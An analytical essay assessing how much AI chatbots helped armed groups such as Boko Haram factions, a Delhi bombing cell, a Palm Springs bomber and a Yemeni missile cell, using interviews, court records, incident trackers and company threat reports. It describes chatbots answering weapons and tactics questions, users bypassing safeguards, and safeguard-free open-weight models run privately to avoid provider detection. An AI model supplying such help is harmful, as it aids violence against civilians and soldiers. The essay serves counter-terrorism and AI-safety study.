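Switching to smaller units can also inflate the number of attacks. A group that divides 200 men into ten parties may carry out ten recorded attacks where the same 200 used to carry out one. If ISWAP did this on a large scale, part of the rise in its attacks in 2025 could reflect how it divided its forces.

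Army reports and witnesses could show how many attackers took part in each raid and how many died, before and after the first training session. A better comparison would be between commanders who attended the session for 30 to 50 leaders and commanders in similar districts who did not. If those who attended switched to smaller units months earlier, the training probably contributed. But the faction chose who attended, and presumably chose its more capable people. Even a clear difference would measure the effect of the whole course, including anything the visitors taught without a chatbot. The best evidence that the chatbot suggested smaller units would be the conversation itself, from a seized laptop or a provider's records.

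### Motorcycles over trenches

The second claimed gain was learning to jump a defensive trench on motorcycles. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group turned to chatbots after the trench stopped an assault on a military base. A former ISWAP member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles make jumps in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. He said that after repeated practice they could clear the trench the next time they attacked. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

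This is better evidence of improved performance than the story about smaller units, because the fighters reportedly could not cross the trench before and could afterwards. But before they succeeded, they had watched a film, consulted a chatbot and practised, and 18 of them had died practising. The film supplied the idea, so the chatbot can at most have supplied instructions. Stunt riders also learned to jump obstacles through practice and injuries, long before chatbots existed.

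The chatbot helped if it reduced the number of riders who died before the others learned to jump. If the 26 men were everybody who tried, fewer than a third succeeded, which suggests the instruction was not very good. Without a chatbot, more might have died, or the commanders might have given up on the film and found a less dangerous way past the trench. In the second case, the chatbot's uplift was probably negative.

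Eight riders who jump a trench still have to fight the soldiers behind it, so the jump improved the operation only if the second assault went better than it would have by another route. This account should be easier to check than most claims by former fighters because the trench has a fixed location. An analyst who knew the name of the base and the month could look for the trench in satellite images and compare what soldiers and residents remember of the two assaults. ISWAP films many of its attacks and may have filmed this one.

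Juelich said in the podcast that trenches had been an obstacle in the past but "then not anymore". This implies a lasting effect, the strongest kind of effect, and would need evidence from more than one base. Soldiers can respond by digging a wider trench, which is much easier than training another eight riders at the same rate of loss. Many news reports have repeated the story, but they all rely on Juelich's interviews, so they do not make it more certain.

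Asking how to jump a motorcycle over a ditch is also not obviously dangerous, as eNCA's article points out, so a provider that did everything right might still have answered.

### Captured weapons and drones

Identifying and maintaining captured weapons is a less dramatic use of chatbots, but it better shows what they added. Boko Haram takes much of its weaponry from soldiers and sometimes captures equipment that nobody in the camp recognises. Fighters used to ask contacts in the Islamic State network and wait for a reply or a visit from a trainer. Now, Juelich's interviewees said, commanders ask a chatbot what the weapon is and how to maintain it.

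The former members also described the old method, which partly shows what would have happened without chatbots. The group would often have got the same answer later from a contact. The uplift is therefore the time saved, plus the answers that no contact would have known. A search engine could probably have answered some of these questions too. Records of when soldiers lost a particular weapon and when the group first used it could show whether the delay had shortened.

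The boldest claim, which Juelich made in Byman and colleagues' podcast, is that AI helped ISWAP arm drones. According to her interviewees, the group had experimented for a long time, using the internet and foreign help, before AI provided the specific answers it needed. She argues that this was a new capability for ISWAP even though other groups already had it, and that analysts set the bar too high if they count only weapons nobody has used before. Her argument is fair when the aim is to measure uplift.

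The timing also fits, since ISWAP's first publicly documented armed drone attack came in December 2024, after the AI training had reportedly begun. But people tend to credit whatever they tried last, and after a long series of experiments the group may have been close to succeeding anyway. It was also getting advice from the Islamic State network, which had dropped munitions from drones in Mosul years earlier.

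### How far to trust the testimony

The testimony is fairly convincing evidence that the factions used chatbots. Former members of both ISWAP and JAS described outside trainers, dedicated units and restricted access, and because the two factions are enemies, they had no obvious reason to agree on a false story. Klein told France 24 that the interviews support what his own research had begun to find. According to Dominican Republic Post, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a pro-Islamic State forum where supporters were teaching one another to use AI.

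The matching accounts from former members of the factions would be weaker evidence if the interviewees had talked to one another after leaving, or if the questions had suggested the answers. The accounts are also better evidence of what the groups did than of how well it worked.

Some former members admitted to wrong answers, failed experiments and a shortage of people who could use the tools well, which they would have left out if they were boasting. Others made stronger claims, including a former ISWAP commander who told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." However, other interviewees said that the chatbots sometimes refused to answer.

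Interviews with survivors will make chatbots' bomb-making advice look safer than it was, because a bomb-maker who followed bad advice may not have lived to be interviewed. Those who followed good advice could still describe it, as did the former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

Former members also have interests that may shape their accounts, even if nobody lies. Someone who hopes for lenient treatment may prefer to say that a machine or a foreigner worked out how to improve a bomb. A former commander may like to remember his unit as modern, and a person who knows that the visitor from Cambridge studies technology may emphasise it to please her. Memory is also a problem, since the first training sessions took place about two years or more before the interviews. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) gives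 the date of one session, described by a former commander, only as "sometime during 2023 or 2024".

The names of the chatbots provide a partial check on the dates. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so trainers could have demonstrated it at any point in the period. Grok reached its first users in November 2023, and Google gave its chatbot the name Gemini in February 2024, so neither name fits a session in early 2023. DeepSeek's chatbot became widely available only in January 2025, after most of the interviewees had left.

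Chow nevertheless lists DeepSeek among the group's key tools. The one former member who could speak about 2025 may have used it. Others may have tried an earlier, much less known version, or heard of it only after leaving. DeepSeek was probably a routine tool for only the last few months the interviews cover, though the discrepancy does not discredit them. Knowing which interviewees named DeepSeek and when each of them left would help clarify this.

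Former members, however honest, cannot know what the group would have achieved without AI, so the gains they report are the weakest part of the evidence. One former member said that the group's bombs used to be less powerful, "but then they studied it", and credited AI with the improvement. Study and practice could have produced stronger bombs without AI. Even volunteers in controlled trials have misjudged how much AI helped them.

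Witnesses who knew nothing about the chatbots could help check the former members' accounts. *Unseen advances quiet offensives*, a 2025 study of ISWAP's resurgence, drew on community leaders, security officials and humanitarian workers as well as former combatants. A soldier or villager who survived a raid could say how many attackers came and how they crossed the trench. Specialists who follow the fighting around Lake Chad month by month could then match the accounts to particular attacks. Public comments from scholars such as Klein and Bacon are useful for judging whether the findings are plausible, but they do not check the accounts against independent evidence of the attacks.

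Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the interview evidence is "not perfect" on its own but could become very valuable when combined with intelligence reports and the AI companies' own data.

### The companies' response

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity, designs its systems to refuse to help with weapons or violence, and can close accounts and work with law enforcement. Anthropic described its automated safeguards and threat-intelligence teams and added that "no single company can counter these threats alone".

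AI companies have also argued that their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. They may be right, and the interviews cannot disprove this because the latest testimony ends in mid-2025. Juelich welcomes the improvements but says that people can still bypass the newest models' safeguards and that some providers' protections are much weaker than others'. In December she cited a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators had obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The report is evidence of what the models will produce, but not of how much Boko Haram gained from them.

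In the statements the Washington Examiner quoted, neither company confirmed or disputed that Boko Haram had accounts. Both could find out more easily than any interviewer. The software on the laptops may have hidden the users' locations, but paid subscriptions leave payment records, and some of the conversations may still exist. A provider that identified the accounts could publish the dates of use, the number of accounts and the share of requests it refused without revealing what anybody asked. It could also check whether the questions about motorcycles came before the fighters began to practise or only after the first of them had died.

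## What incident trackers, court cases and company reports can show

Few researchers get to interview members of armed groups, so most public evidence of chatbot misuse comes from trackers of reported cases, court documents in which prosecutors describe suspects' chatbot use, and AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. These records are good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot helped them.

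### Incident trackers

An incident tracker is a list of cases that fit a set rule, drawn from news stories, court papers and other public material. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, keeps one and also tests what information would-be attackers can get from models. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) puts the tracker's total at more than 30 public cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

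A case qualifies if AI "acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence". This excludes pure propaganda, but "mass violence" can include attacks with no political aim. The criterion is less clear about cases where the model refused to answer or gave useless advice.

Tech Against Terrorism did not publish these totals separately for organised groups and lone attackers. This matters because an insurgent army that has used chatbots for two years and a teenager who asked a few questions could each appear as one case. The early cases in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) all involved individuals: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and a device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. Wells was unsure whether the incident was terrorism in at least two of the three cases.

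The 70 deaths occurred in cases where someone used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them. If a man asks a chatbot for directions to a building, goes there and kills eight people, the total could include all eight deaths, even though he could have used a map instead.

Automated trackers can turn this kind of link into a claim about cause. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has a summary that describes chatbots' answers as "resulting in deaths and material damage". The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns against reporting it as its official view, but someone counting incidents could easily miss the warning.

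Trackers now provide evidence that people have used AI in terrorist plots and attacks. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, could still call the threat "purely theoretical" without more evidence of use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports on a separate database of plots and attacks in which people used AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, visualize a planned attack, and get step-by-step advice in conversation. Wells, however, found no public case up to September 2025 in which AI had supplied something difficult to get by other means.

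### The Delhi bombing

On 10 November 2025 a Kashmiri doctor, Umar un Nabi, set off a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing himself and 11 other people and injuring 29, according to The Week (2026). A charge sheet filed by India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) in May 2026 alleges that another member of the cell, Jasir Bilal Wani, used YouTube and ChatGPT to look up how to make a rocket. The NIA calls this the "democratisation of terror technology" (The Week, *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?*, 2026).

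But the weapon that killed people in Delhi was a car bomb. Telangana Today's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, describes the bomb as containing a different explosive from the rockets the cell had tested in a forest. The cell had developed that explosive through its own experiments. Wani assembled the bomb's trigger from parts he had ordered online, but PTI's account does not connect ChatGPT to the trigger.

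The Week's article reports that Wani used the two services to learn about bomb designs and explosive mixtures as well as rockets. The question PTI quotes is about a rocket. India TV (2026) quotes the same question but relied on PTI's reading of the charge sheet, so it is not independent confirmation.

These reports give Wani's question but not ChatGPT's answer, so it is impossible to tell what the chatbot gave him that a search engine would not have. It may have explained something more clearly than a video or answered a follow-up question, or it may have refused. Wani later built working rockets in front of bomb-disposal experts, but by then he had also watched tutorials, carried out field tests and received guidance from Nabi, who had researched rockets himself.

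"Democratisation" describes this cell poorly. Three of the alleged participants were doctors employed at a university, and Nabi paid for the parts. Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast* reports the allegation that Nabi had been rebuilding the group since early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. If Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes the bombing, the 11 victims account for about a sixth of the deaths it records, even though the reported question was about a weapon the cell did not use in the attack.

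### The Palm Springs bombing

American investigators had better records of a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The attacker, Guy Edward Bartkus, died, and four bystanders went to hospital. According to prosecutors quoted in the Long Beach Post, records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching powerful explosives in January, three days before a visit from an alleged accomplice named Park.

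According to iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, the discussion centred on how to produce the most powerful blast. A chatbot can combine information from several sources and adapt it to what the user has. A search engine would have left more of that work to Bartkus. This advantage is plausible, but the public accounts do not include the chatbot's answers, so nobody can check whether they were correct or went beyond what a search would have found.

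Bartkus also had help from Park, whom he could have asked three days later if he had not had the chatbot. Park had been buying a chemical used in explosives since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and shipped large amounts of it to Bartkus. Police searching Park's home found handwritten notes of explosive equations, according to Kyabram Free Press. Bartkus's relatives told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage.

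The evidence connecting the conversation to the bomb is also incomplete. Investigators thought the bomb might have contained the chemical Park supplied, but OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that they could not confirm this. The case is therefore strong evidence that Bartkus used a chatbot for research, but only weak evidence that its answers affected the explosion.

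The AI Incident Database entry on the bombing lists the Justice Department's press release alongside articles from CNBC and *The New York Times*. The list makes the event easy to look up, but most of the articles about Bartkus's chatbot use trace back to the same criminal complaint.

Court documents will rarely show whether AI made a suspect more capable, because prosecutors do not need to prove that it did. Asking a chatbot about explosives helps to prove that a suspect intended to build a bomb, even if the reply was wrong. Prosecutors have no reason to check whether a Google search would have given the same information, though a defence lawyer might. Court documents also overrepresent places where police seize phones and bring suspects to trial, and will probably never mention an insurgent who dies in a raid near Lake Chad.

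### What companies report about banned accounts

AI companies can read both users' questions and their models' answers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They try to identify who is behind it. They also ban the accounts and publish some of the cases.

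OpenAI's recent reports describe no cases involving armed groups. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, and the abuses OpenAI (2025) lists are state repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) cover scams, influence operations and a probable Chinese effort to gather information on Americans. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. In August the company announced a ban on ChatGPT accounts spreading pro-Kremlin content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

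Former Boko Haram members nevertheless named ChatGPT among the tools their units used. OpenAI may not have found the units' accounts, or it may have found them and not disclosed them, perhaps at the request of an intelligence agency. The former members may also have been wrong, though their descriptions of chatbot use are fairly convincing.

Companies can also know about a case long before the public does. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes an attack in which the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT for planning. OpenAI had not contacted local police, although its safety team had recommended it.

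What companies report also depends on what they look for. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and finds that none treats terrorism as a separate risk, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three companies ban terrorist use in their policies, but readers cannot tell from a ban how often anyone breaks it. Heath, who runs an AI safety company and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends a dedicated channel for companies and governments to share intelligence on terrorists' use of AI.

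### A weapons cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the closest case to an armed group in these company reports. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

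Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthis are an obvious candidate because they control much of northern Yemen and have a missile programme, but the location alone does not prove a connection. If the cell worked for the Houthis, it was far from a typical low-resource group.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. This is much better evidence of reliance on a chatbot than a former fighter's memory, because Anthropic could see what the users asked and when. It does not show that Claude improved the rocket, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

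Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is close to the usual meaning. However, its "Weapons development uplift" diagram for the Yemen case shows the engineering stages in which the cell used Claude, which measures how widely the cell used the model. To estimate uplift, an analyst would need to know how far the cell would have got without Claude, using its own engineers, open-source autopilot software and any foreign advisers. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and hardware.

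The case is still a harder test of Wells's view than the earlier ones. A search engine can find an autopilot program, but it cannot adapt the code to a particular flight computer, and engineers who can may be scarce in northern Yemen. Claude probably saved the cell a good deal of time on programming, but this would have shortened the whole project only if programming was holding it up, rather than something else, such as making the rocket.

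Anthropic also banned an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile public ship and aircraft identifiers and write scripts for searching commercial satellite images, to track American naval forces. The same kinds of public data matter in the Red Sea, but Anthropic does not report that the Houthis received any of the results. A state sponsor could pass such information to an armed group without the group using a chatbot, and the group's own accounts would then contain no evidence of the AI's help.

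Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they are unlikely to include routine requests such as a commander asking how to clean a captured rifle. Anthropic also identified conventional weapons as a new category of misuse after its November 2025 report, so the lack of such cases in earlier reports is poor evidence that nobody was using Claude for weapons.

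### Open-weight models on private computers

None of these court cases or company reports documents an insurgent or terrorist group running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Boko Haram reportedly used Meta AI and DeepSeek, whose makers also publish model weights, but using their hosted chatbots is different from running a model locally. Lyammouri's remark to Al Jazeera about offline tools such as Mistral is more relevant, but it is a general observation rather than a documented case.

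Better-resourced users have run models privately. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a self-hosted model. Someone involved in a Chinese influence operation used ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports, which is how OpenAI learned that the operation used locally deployed models.

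In each of these cases, the company found out about the private model because the user also had an account on its hosted service.

Without such an account, private use leaves few traces. A download from a model-sharing site looks much like any other download, and people can copy the file from one laptop to another without going online. The main evidence would be the computer, if soldiers captured it intact and somebody examined it for signs of AI use as well as for phone numbers and videos.

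The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that cases are rare. Suppose each group that uses a private model has a 1 percent chance of being publicly exposed. Even with 100 such groups, there would be a 37 percent chance that none would be exposed. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent, the lack of known cases would be much stronger evidence, because even ten groups would all go unnoticed only about 11 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, but it is probably much lower for private models than for hosted ones.

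Some evidence suggests that private use was uncommon in the past. Boko Haram's units managed paid accounts on several services even though the chatbots sometimes refused to answer, which suggests that they either found hosted models more useful or did not know how to run their own. Most of that evidence predates 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

### The missing denominators

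Wells points out that as more people use chatbots instead of search engines, chatbots will turn up in more terrorism investigations. A rise in known cases therefore does not necessarily mean that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Suppose police uncover 200 plots every year, and the share in which plotters use a chatbot for research rises from 5 to 15 percent. The number of AI cases would triple from 10 to 30, even if plots became no more common or effective.

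To find out whether the chatbot users were more successful, an analyst would also need to know what happened in the other 170 plots. If 12 of the 30 chatbot users carried out an attack, their success rate would be 40 percent. That would be twice the other plotters' rate if 20 percent of them succeeded, but lower than their rate if half did. Trackers that record only AI cases cannot provide this comparison. Police forces could provide it by recording in every terrorism case whether the suspect had used a chatbot.

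Even those records would miss some failures. A plotter who gives up after a refusal or a string of bad answers may never come to anyone's attention, which would make chatbots look more useful than they are. Other plotters may get caught because a chatbot provider alerts the police, which would make chatbots look less useful than they are.

Police and providers can roughly estimate undetected use of hosted models by comparing their lists of plotters. Suppose police independently identify 20 plotters who used a particular chatbot, and the provider had already flagged five of them. This suggests that the provider flags about a quarter of such users. If it has flagged 40 plotters in total, about 160 have used the chatbot. The method works only if the two lists are independent, so cases in which one side tipped off the other have to be removed first. Plotters careless enough for the police to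 catch may also be easier for a provider to spot, in which case the true total would be higher than 160.

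## Why armed groups take up some technologies and leave others

Outsiders who cannot tell whether an armed group is using a tool can still ask whether such groups usually adopt that kind of tool. Researchers have studied this question for dynamite, rifles, suicide bombing and drones, and their theories now shape predictions about AI. The theories can suggest what a group would have used instead of a new tool, and whether clumsy early use is likely to improve, but they do not estimate uplift.

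### What makes a technology attractive

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin examines how new technologies have given small violent groups more power. Two of her main examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, which were less advanced than governments' best weapons but available to ordinary people. A review in War on the Rocks describes how factories across the Warsaw Pact, Egypt and China put tens of thousands of Kalashnikovs onto legal and illegal markets, and concludes that the rifle's spread was as critical as its invention.

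Cronin expects violent groups to favour technologies that are cheap, accessible, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. She also expects them to prefer products that are effective, useful for several purposes, sold commercially, easy to customise and no longer new. Broekaert and Clarke note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that, in her account, these technologies also come in clusters and reinforce one another. A cheap drone, for example, is more useful to a group that also has smartphones and somewhere to post the video.

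According to Small Wars Journal, Cronin also distinguishes open technological revolutions, in which the public can easily get the technology, from closed ones, such as nuclear weapons. Chatbots mostly belong to an open revolution, although the provider of a hosted model can block a user.

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman had published a similar list in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006). *Country-level firearm availability and terrorism* gives its nine features, which spell MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Clarke and Newman were applying situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by removing opportunities for it. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2018) reviewed ten years of research and found much support for that approach,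 but also found that problems with data and methods had prevented a full evaluation of the MURDEROUS list.

Nobody has empirically validated either checklist. Ease of access does seem to explain much of terrorists' preference for guns, but that supports only one of the nine items. Clarke and Newman's companion list for targets, EVIL DONE, gives some reason for caution, because Slocombe and Monaghan report that its predictions tended not to match real data in the few cases where researchers compared them.

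A proper test would need to include technologies that groups could have adopted but didn't. Dynamite and the Kalashnikov were both great successes, so studying them does not reveal how many equally cheap and simple products armed groups ignored. The lists of criteria are also too easy to fit to a case after the fact. Broekaert and Clarke use Cronin's theory to explain the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which the attacker scouted the area with smart glasses and rented an electric truck through a peer-to-peer service. But most products on sale in 2025 would meet several of her criteria. A review published by the American Physical Society criticizes Cronin for not making a strong case that terrorists can carry out the attacks she fears.

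### What makes a group able to use it

Two groups with access to the same product may use it very differently. Michael Horowitz studied why some groups took up suicide bombing and others did not. According to Broekaert and Clarke's summary, he concluded that ideology matters less than a group's internal capacity to change and its links to other groups, especially those also trying new methods. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, similarly explains drone adoption through a combination of factors inside the group and help or opportunities from outside.

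Religious objections are a weaker barrier to adopting technology than outsiders might expect. *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021), by ICSR, a London research centre on radicalisation, drew on thousands of internal Islamic State documents and hundreds of doctrinal texts. The Arabic word *bid'a*, often translated as "innovation", refers to heresy and does not cover new technology. ICSR's *Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021) distinguishes material things such as phones and vehicles, which are neutral, from objects that express another religion or view of life, such as an ornamental crucifix.

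Doctrine can affect how supporters use a tool. After Islamic State's attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter posted an AI-generated news bulletin about it. Other supporters argued over whether Muslims were allowed to use tools that unbelievers had trained on their own data. Broekaert and Clarke found that supporters kept making the videos but blurred the newsreader's face in later ones, apparently to respect a prohibition on creating images of living beings.

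### Tacit knowledge and the Mosul vehicle bombs

Brian Jackson argued in work for the RAND Corporation that a group needs tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Somebody who has 3D-printed several guns and learned why the first ones broke knows things that aren't in the manual. Michael Kenney considers practical experience far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge, and thinks this is why groups put so much effort into learning by doing.

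It is surprising that an organisation can get better at suicide bombing, because the driver dies and takes whatever he has just learned with him. *Under the Hood* (Tveteraas, 2024) uses internal documents and interviews from Mosul and Baghdad to study how Islamic State nevertheless improved its vehicle bombs between 2014 and 2017. Although the drivers changed with every attack, the group kept the same people, as far as it could, in support, coordination and production, including those who built the vehicles and planned their use.

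Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, Islamic State's bombs became cruder and killed fewer people. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers. A besieged group also loses workshops and supplies, which may explain part of the decline. But if written instructions had been enough, the engineers' replacements should have been able to maintain the quality while materials lasted.

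A group that has just lost its engineers might gain more from a chatbot than one that still has them, if the chatbot can supply some of what they knew. But the user has to notice the right details and describe them accurately, and a beginner often doesn't know which details matter.

### Four phases of adoption

Groups often fail with a technology before they succeed with it. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, divide the process into four phases:

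1. *Early adoption*: the group tries a new technology and does badly with it.
2. *Iteration*: companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits while it continues to experiment.
3. *Breakthrough*: the group's success rate rises markedly.
4. *Competition*: governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side keeps adapting to the other.

Drones took about twenty years to reach the third phase. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fitted out a remote-controlled helicopter to spray nerve gas, but it crashed the second time the cult tried to use it. By 2014, Islamic State could buy quadcopters that were cheap and easy to fly. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear date the group's first known success with an armed drone to October 2016 in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (2020). Kurdish and French forces shot the drone down, and it then exploded,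 killing two Kurdish fighters and injuring two French soldiers. By 2018 researchers had counted 155 manufacturers of counter-drone systems.

Islamic State's "virtual plotters", who guided attackers over the internet, went through the phases much faster. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, was the first to become internationally known. He often contacted recruits through Twitter messages, and police arrested almost all of these recruits. Hussain was mobilising people faster than anyone had before, but an analyst who counted only successful attacks would have put the uplift near zero. Later plotters kept his approach and moved to more secure apps. In March 2016, a team of suicide bombers who had coordinated with one of these later plotters killed more than 30 people in Brussels.

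Measured uplift depends on the timing of the study. A study during early adoption will probably underestimate what the tool can eventually do, while one conducted just after a breakthrough will probably overestimate the tool's lasting effect.

The four phases are less useful for prediction. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues reasonably acknowledge that success is not inevitable and that some groups do well at the first attempt, but this means almost any history would fit. Their two main cases, drones and social media, are also both technologies that armed groups eventually used successfully. An analyst looking at a failed experiment still has to work out whether it resembles Aum's helicopter in 1994 or one of the many ideas that groups abandoned.

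In their 2019 report, they judged armed groups likely to adopt deepfakes and chatbots within five years. By 2024, Islamic State supporters were circulating AI-generated newsreaders. The forecast was right about chatbots too, but they expected groups to use chatbots to post inflammatory messages and find recruits, while former Boko Haram members describe using them as advisers. Predicting that a group will adopt a popular product is easier than predicting how the group will use it.

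### The sceptical case

Sceptics about generative AI start from its affordances, meaning what its users can do with it. These depend on the user as well as the design. The Provisional IRA, for example, built bombs with a pocket timer that a Swiss company sold to remind drivers about parking meters. A tool has a *false affordance* when it seems to help but doesn't. For example, a chatbot may invent a confident answer, and the people who know least about the subject are the most likely to believe it.

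The sceptics accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more, but expect it to make existing work more efficient rather than transform what groups can do. A group could already study a target from a laptop using maps, photographs and official websites, and a chatbot mainly speeds up that research. Sceptics also think terrorists have usually adopted new means of communication early, from newspapers to social media, but have been slower to change how they attack. They therefore expect AI to matter more for propaganda than for weapons.

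Internet access is another limit. Only about 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique, both of which face serious insurgencies, used the internet in 2025. Earlier warnings have also held up poorly. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

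Broekaert and Clarke doubt predictions of catastrophe and worry more about gradual change. They think AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but makes the more likely ones only moderately worse. When they searched Islamic State's main chat server, they found supporters discussing explosives, cyberattacks and computer code for drones. Participants in the drone discussion suggested that a chatbot could write the code, but they did not share any. Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether more had happened in private channels.

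### The advice in *Voice of Khorasan*

Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), was the first to publish guidance on AI for its supporters. An article in the June 2025 issue of its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, called the use of AI *fard al-'ayn*, a personal duty of every Muslim. ISKP soon withdrew that claim as a mistake. Some researchers think other jihadist groups had ridiculed it. The rest of the article stayed in circulation, and the next issue also covered AI.

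Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. It compared ordinary chatbots, warned readers about privacy, and listed permissible uses, such as coming up with ideas for a halal business like modest fashion. A detection tool classified one passage urging readers to learn about AI as entirely AI-generated. Neither issue discussed using AI to plan or carry out attacks.

The magazine is good evidence of what ISKP was willing to tell the public, but not of what Islamic State's branches could do. The former members said foreign jihadists had been teaching Boko Haram commanders to use chatbots since 2023, long before the article appeared. An organisation has obvious reasons to keep such training out of a magazine that intelligence agencies read. Anyone judging the network's competence by *Voice of Khorasan* in the summer of 2025 would have badly underestimated it.

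### The case for greater concern

The sceptics' criteria can also support the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, available, adaptable and hard to detect, they should find an open-weight model very attractive once somebody has removed its safeguards. Some Islamic State supporters already value the privacy of running a model locally. One told others on the chat server that with a local model "you can ask it anything without worrying". Another claimed to have used one to write code.

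This argument is strong on secrecy but weaker on simplicity and quality, as a comparison with a hosted chatbot shows.

| Feature | Hosted chatbot | Private model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable | Yes, with an account | Yes, as a download |
| Uncomplicated | Very | Less so, and the largest models need expensive hardware |
| Undetectable | No, the provider can see its use | Largely |
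| Effective | More capable, but sometimes refuses | Rarely refuses, but weaker if it has to run on a laptop |
| Secure against withdrawal | No | Yes |

Removing a model's safeguards can also make its other answers worse. A group could avoid the hardware problem by using an altered model hosted by somebody else, but then it would have to trust whoever ran the service. As small models improve, groups will have more reason to run them privately.

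Critics of the sceptics also argue that small gains accumulate, and Broekaert and Clarke likewise think that small efficiencies can compound over time. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 35 percent of the time. If AI raised the chance for every step to 92 percent, the attack would succeed 43 percent of the time, an increase of about a quarter. If AI helped with only three of the steps, the figure would be about 37 percent. Small gains can therefore add up to a large one, but only if AI helps with most of what an attack requires.

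Encouragement may matter as much as information, particularly for someone acting alone. In July 2016 Mohammed Daleel lost his nerve outside a music festival in Germany. An Islamic State plotter told him by message to go to a restaurant instead, and Daleel set off his bomb at a wine bar, killing himself and wounding 15 people. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think he might have given up without the plotter. A compliant chatbot might also keep an isolated attacker from giving up. It would add much less to an insurgent army, whose fighters have commanders and comrades to urge them on.

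### How the predictions fared in Boko Haram

The interviews with former Boko Haram members came out in July 2026, after the sceptics had made their case. If the testimony is broadly right, the group's AI units advised commanders on weapons and tactics, which contradicts the expectation that AI would matter mainly for propaganda.

Low internet access was also a much weaker barrier than national figures suggest, because a faction needs only a few laptops and one connection. Poor access could still limit how many people can use the tools, but Boko Haram's leaders restricted that number anyway.

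The former members complained of wrong answers, so false affordances did appear. The evidence also supports Kenney's emphasis on practice, because the motorcycle riders had to practise repeatedly before they could clear the trench.

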